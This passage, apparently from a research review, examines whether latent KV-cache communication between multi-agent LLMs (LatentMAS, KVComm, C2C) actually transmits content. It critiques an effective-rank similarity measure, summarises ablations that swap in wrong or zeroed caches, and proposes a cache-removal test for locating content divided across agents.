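In *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees*, Patel (2026) found similar redundancy in what agents write. Three copies of Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to act as a methodical solver, a sceptical verifier and a concise expert, each wrote a short line of reasoning for each of 100 school mathematics questions. A separate embedding model turned these texts into vectors. The vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.888 and an effective rank of 2.17, on a scale from 1 (identical directions) to 3 (fully independent directions). Patel calls this redundancy representational collapse and suggests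 that such a committee provides about two independent lines of reasoning.

The effective rank does not support that estimate. Three vectors of equal length with pairwise similarities of 0.888 have an effective rank of about 2.2 by Patel's formula, so the rank adds little information beyond the similarities. The formula uses singular values, which describe how far the vectors extend in each independent direction. If it used their squares, as analyses of variance usually do, the effective rank would be about 1.4. Neither number measures how often the agents make the same mistake.

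Two solutions to the same mathematics problem also share a topic and most of their numbers, and Patel acknowledges that the embeddings partly reflect similar topics rather than similar reasoning. The measured similarity also depends on the embedding model, and another model gave 0.908. When Patel mathematically made the vectors fully independent and used them to weight the agents' votes, accuracy was 83 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for weights from the original vectors. This 4-point gap is only slightly larger than the differences of up to 3 points between repeated runs of the same method. The term "collapse" is misleading because the agents wrote these texts before they exchanged anything, and the similarity comes from their shared model and question.

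None of these measurements can establish what a receiver uses. For that, researchers have to change the message. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, gave LatentMAS receivers either the correct message, a message that the sender had produced for a different question, or no message. They could then split the total effect of communicating into two parts:

total effect = effect of a message about another question + effect of the right content

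For Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics, the total gain was 15.0 percentage points, of which 8.3 came from having any message and 6.7 from having the right one. For Qwen3-8B, the corresponding figures were 8.1 and 1.9. A receiver can therefore do better after a message about an unrelated problem, perhaps because the extra positions affect how it reasons. The figures are imprecise because these tests used only 60 and 40 questions.

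Zhang and Emu also let the receiver generate a message for itself with the same amount of computation. Qwen3-4B did about as well on school mathematics with its own message as with the sender's. Qwen3-8B scored 10 points higher on competition mathematics with the sender's message than with its own, but that is a difference of four questions.

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, ran a much larger test and varied whether the receiver needed the sender at all. In one condition, the sender read a list of four made-up names, each with a made-up code word. The receiver saw only one code word and had to choose the matching name from four options. Since the experimenters generated a new list for each question, the receiver could not know the answer from training. These are the average scores for three systems with a Qwen3-8B receiver:

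| System | Correct cache | Cache from another question |
|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS (full cache, same model) | 100% | 11% |
| KVComm (11 of 36 layers, same model) | 32% | 23% |
| C2C (trained projector, from Qwen2.5-7B) | 23% | 23% |

LatentMAS clearly transmits facts. When its receiver was given the cache from a different question, about 64 per cent of its answers matched the option that would have been correct for that question, so it scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. KVComm transmitted a little information, and the C2C projector had no detectable effect on which name the receiver chose. Cheng and colleagues tested only one released version of C2C, so it might do better with different training.

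The content of the LatentMAS cache hardly mattered on ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver could solve the question alone. For three sizes of Qwen3, the correct cache and one from another question gave results within 2.8 points of each other, and 2.8 points was the average gain over text that Zou and colleagues had reported. On the medical questions, using another question's cache lowered the score by 0.4 points, whereas filling the cache with zeros lowered it by 14.7. An experimenter who tried only zeros could easily have concluded that the agents were exchanging medical knowledge.

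### Message, shared representation or divided computation

When its agents are arranged in a chain, LatentMAS mostly divides one model's computation into stages. A single copy of the model would compute the same keys and values, apart from rounding, if it received the planner's instructions, generated the latent thoughts, then received the critic's instructions, and so on. By the time the system answers, the solver has the whole accumulated cache in its context, so it has access to everything the other agents contributed.

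When the sender has read something the receiver has not, the cache also works as a message in another format. It cannot contain information missing from the sender's prompt and weights, but it can save the receiver work because the sender has already done some of the reasoning. The transcript bound also applies to these messages if the record includes the caches.

A pool of caches from several agents is a more promising place to look for a group representation, since each cache may hold a different part of the content. Deng and colleagues pooled up to eight caches, but only one contained the answer, so the receiver just had to find it.

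To decide between these possibilities, researchers could remove each agent's contribution in turn and check whether the content survives in any one of the others. Suppose planners A and B each publish a cache, and a coordinator reads both and answers a yes-or-no question, with both answers equally likely. The coordinator's accuracy would depend on where the content is:

| Where the content is | Both caches | Without A's | Without B's |
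|---|---|---|---|
| Complete in both caches | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only in A's cache | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Divided so that neither cache is informative alone | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The last row would occur if the planners had independent storm forecasts and the question was whether the forecasts differed. The planners' inputs must be independent and vary between runs, and the coordinator must not be able to guess the answer from its own prompt. The medical results also show why researchers should replace a cache with one that the same agent produced in another run, rather than with zeros or noise.

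With more than two planners, researchers need to test each cache alone as well as remove one cache at a time. Content can be divided among three caches so that any two of them reveal it but no single one does. It would then survive the removal of any one cache.

The test must also include the coordinator. After it has read both caches, researchers could delete them, leave it only the keys and values it has computed since, and ask the question again. If it still answers correctly, it holds the content itself. If it fails, it depended on the pool as a planner with an empty context depends on a notebook, but even then it holds the answer at the moment it replies. Only a program outside the agents could use the joint content without any agent holding it, as with the lock that compares two agents' shares of a secret. Such a program could, for example, send out a second crew whenever the forecasts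 differ.

The experiment by Cheng and colleagues comes close to this test, but it had only one informed sender, so it could produce only the second row. The digit sums in the shared store are closer to the third row, since neither 34 nor 39 alone gives 1,326. In the run described above, both sums were in the store for 71 seconds before either partner read the other's. During that time the store held enough information to determine the answer, which no agent could have given, but nothing was using that information. Once the partners had read each other's entries, each could compute the answer alone.
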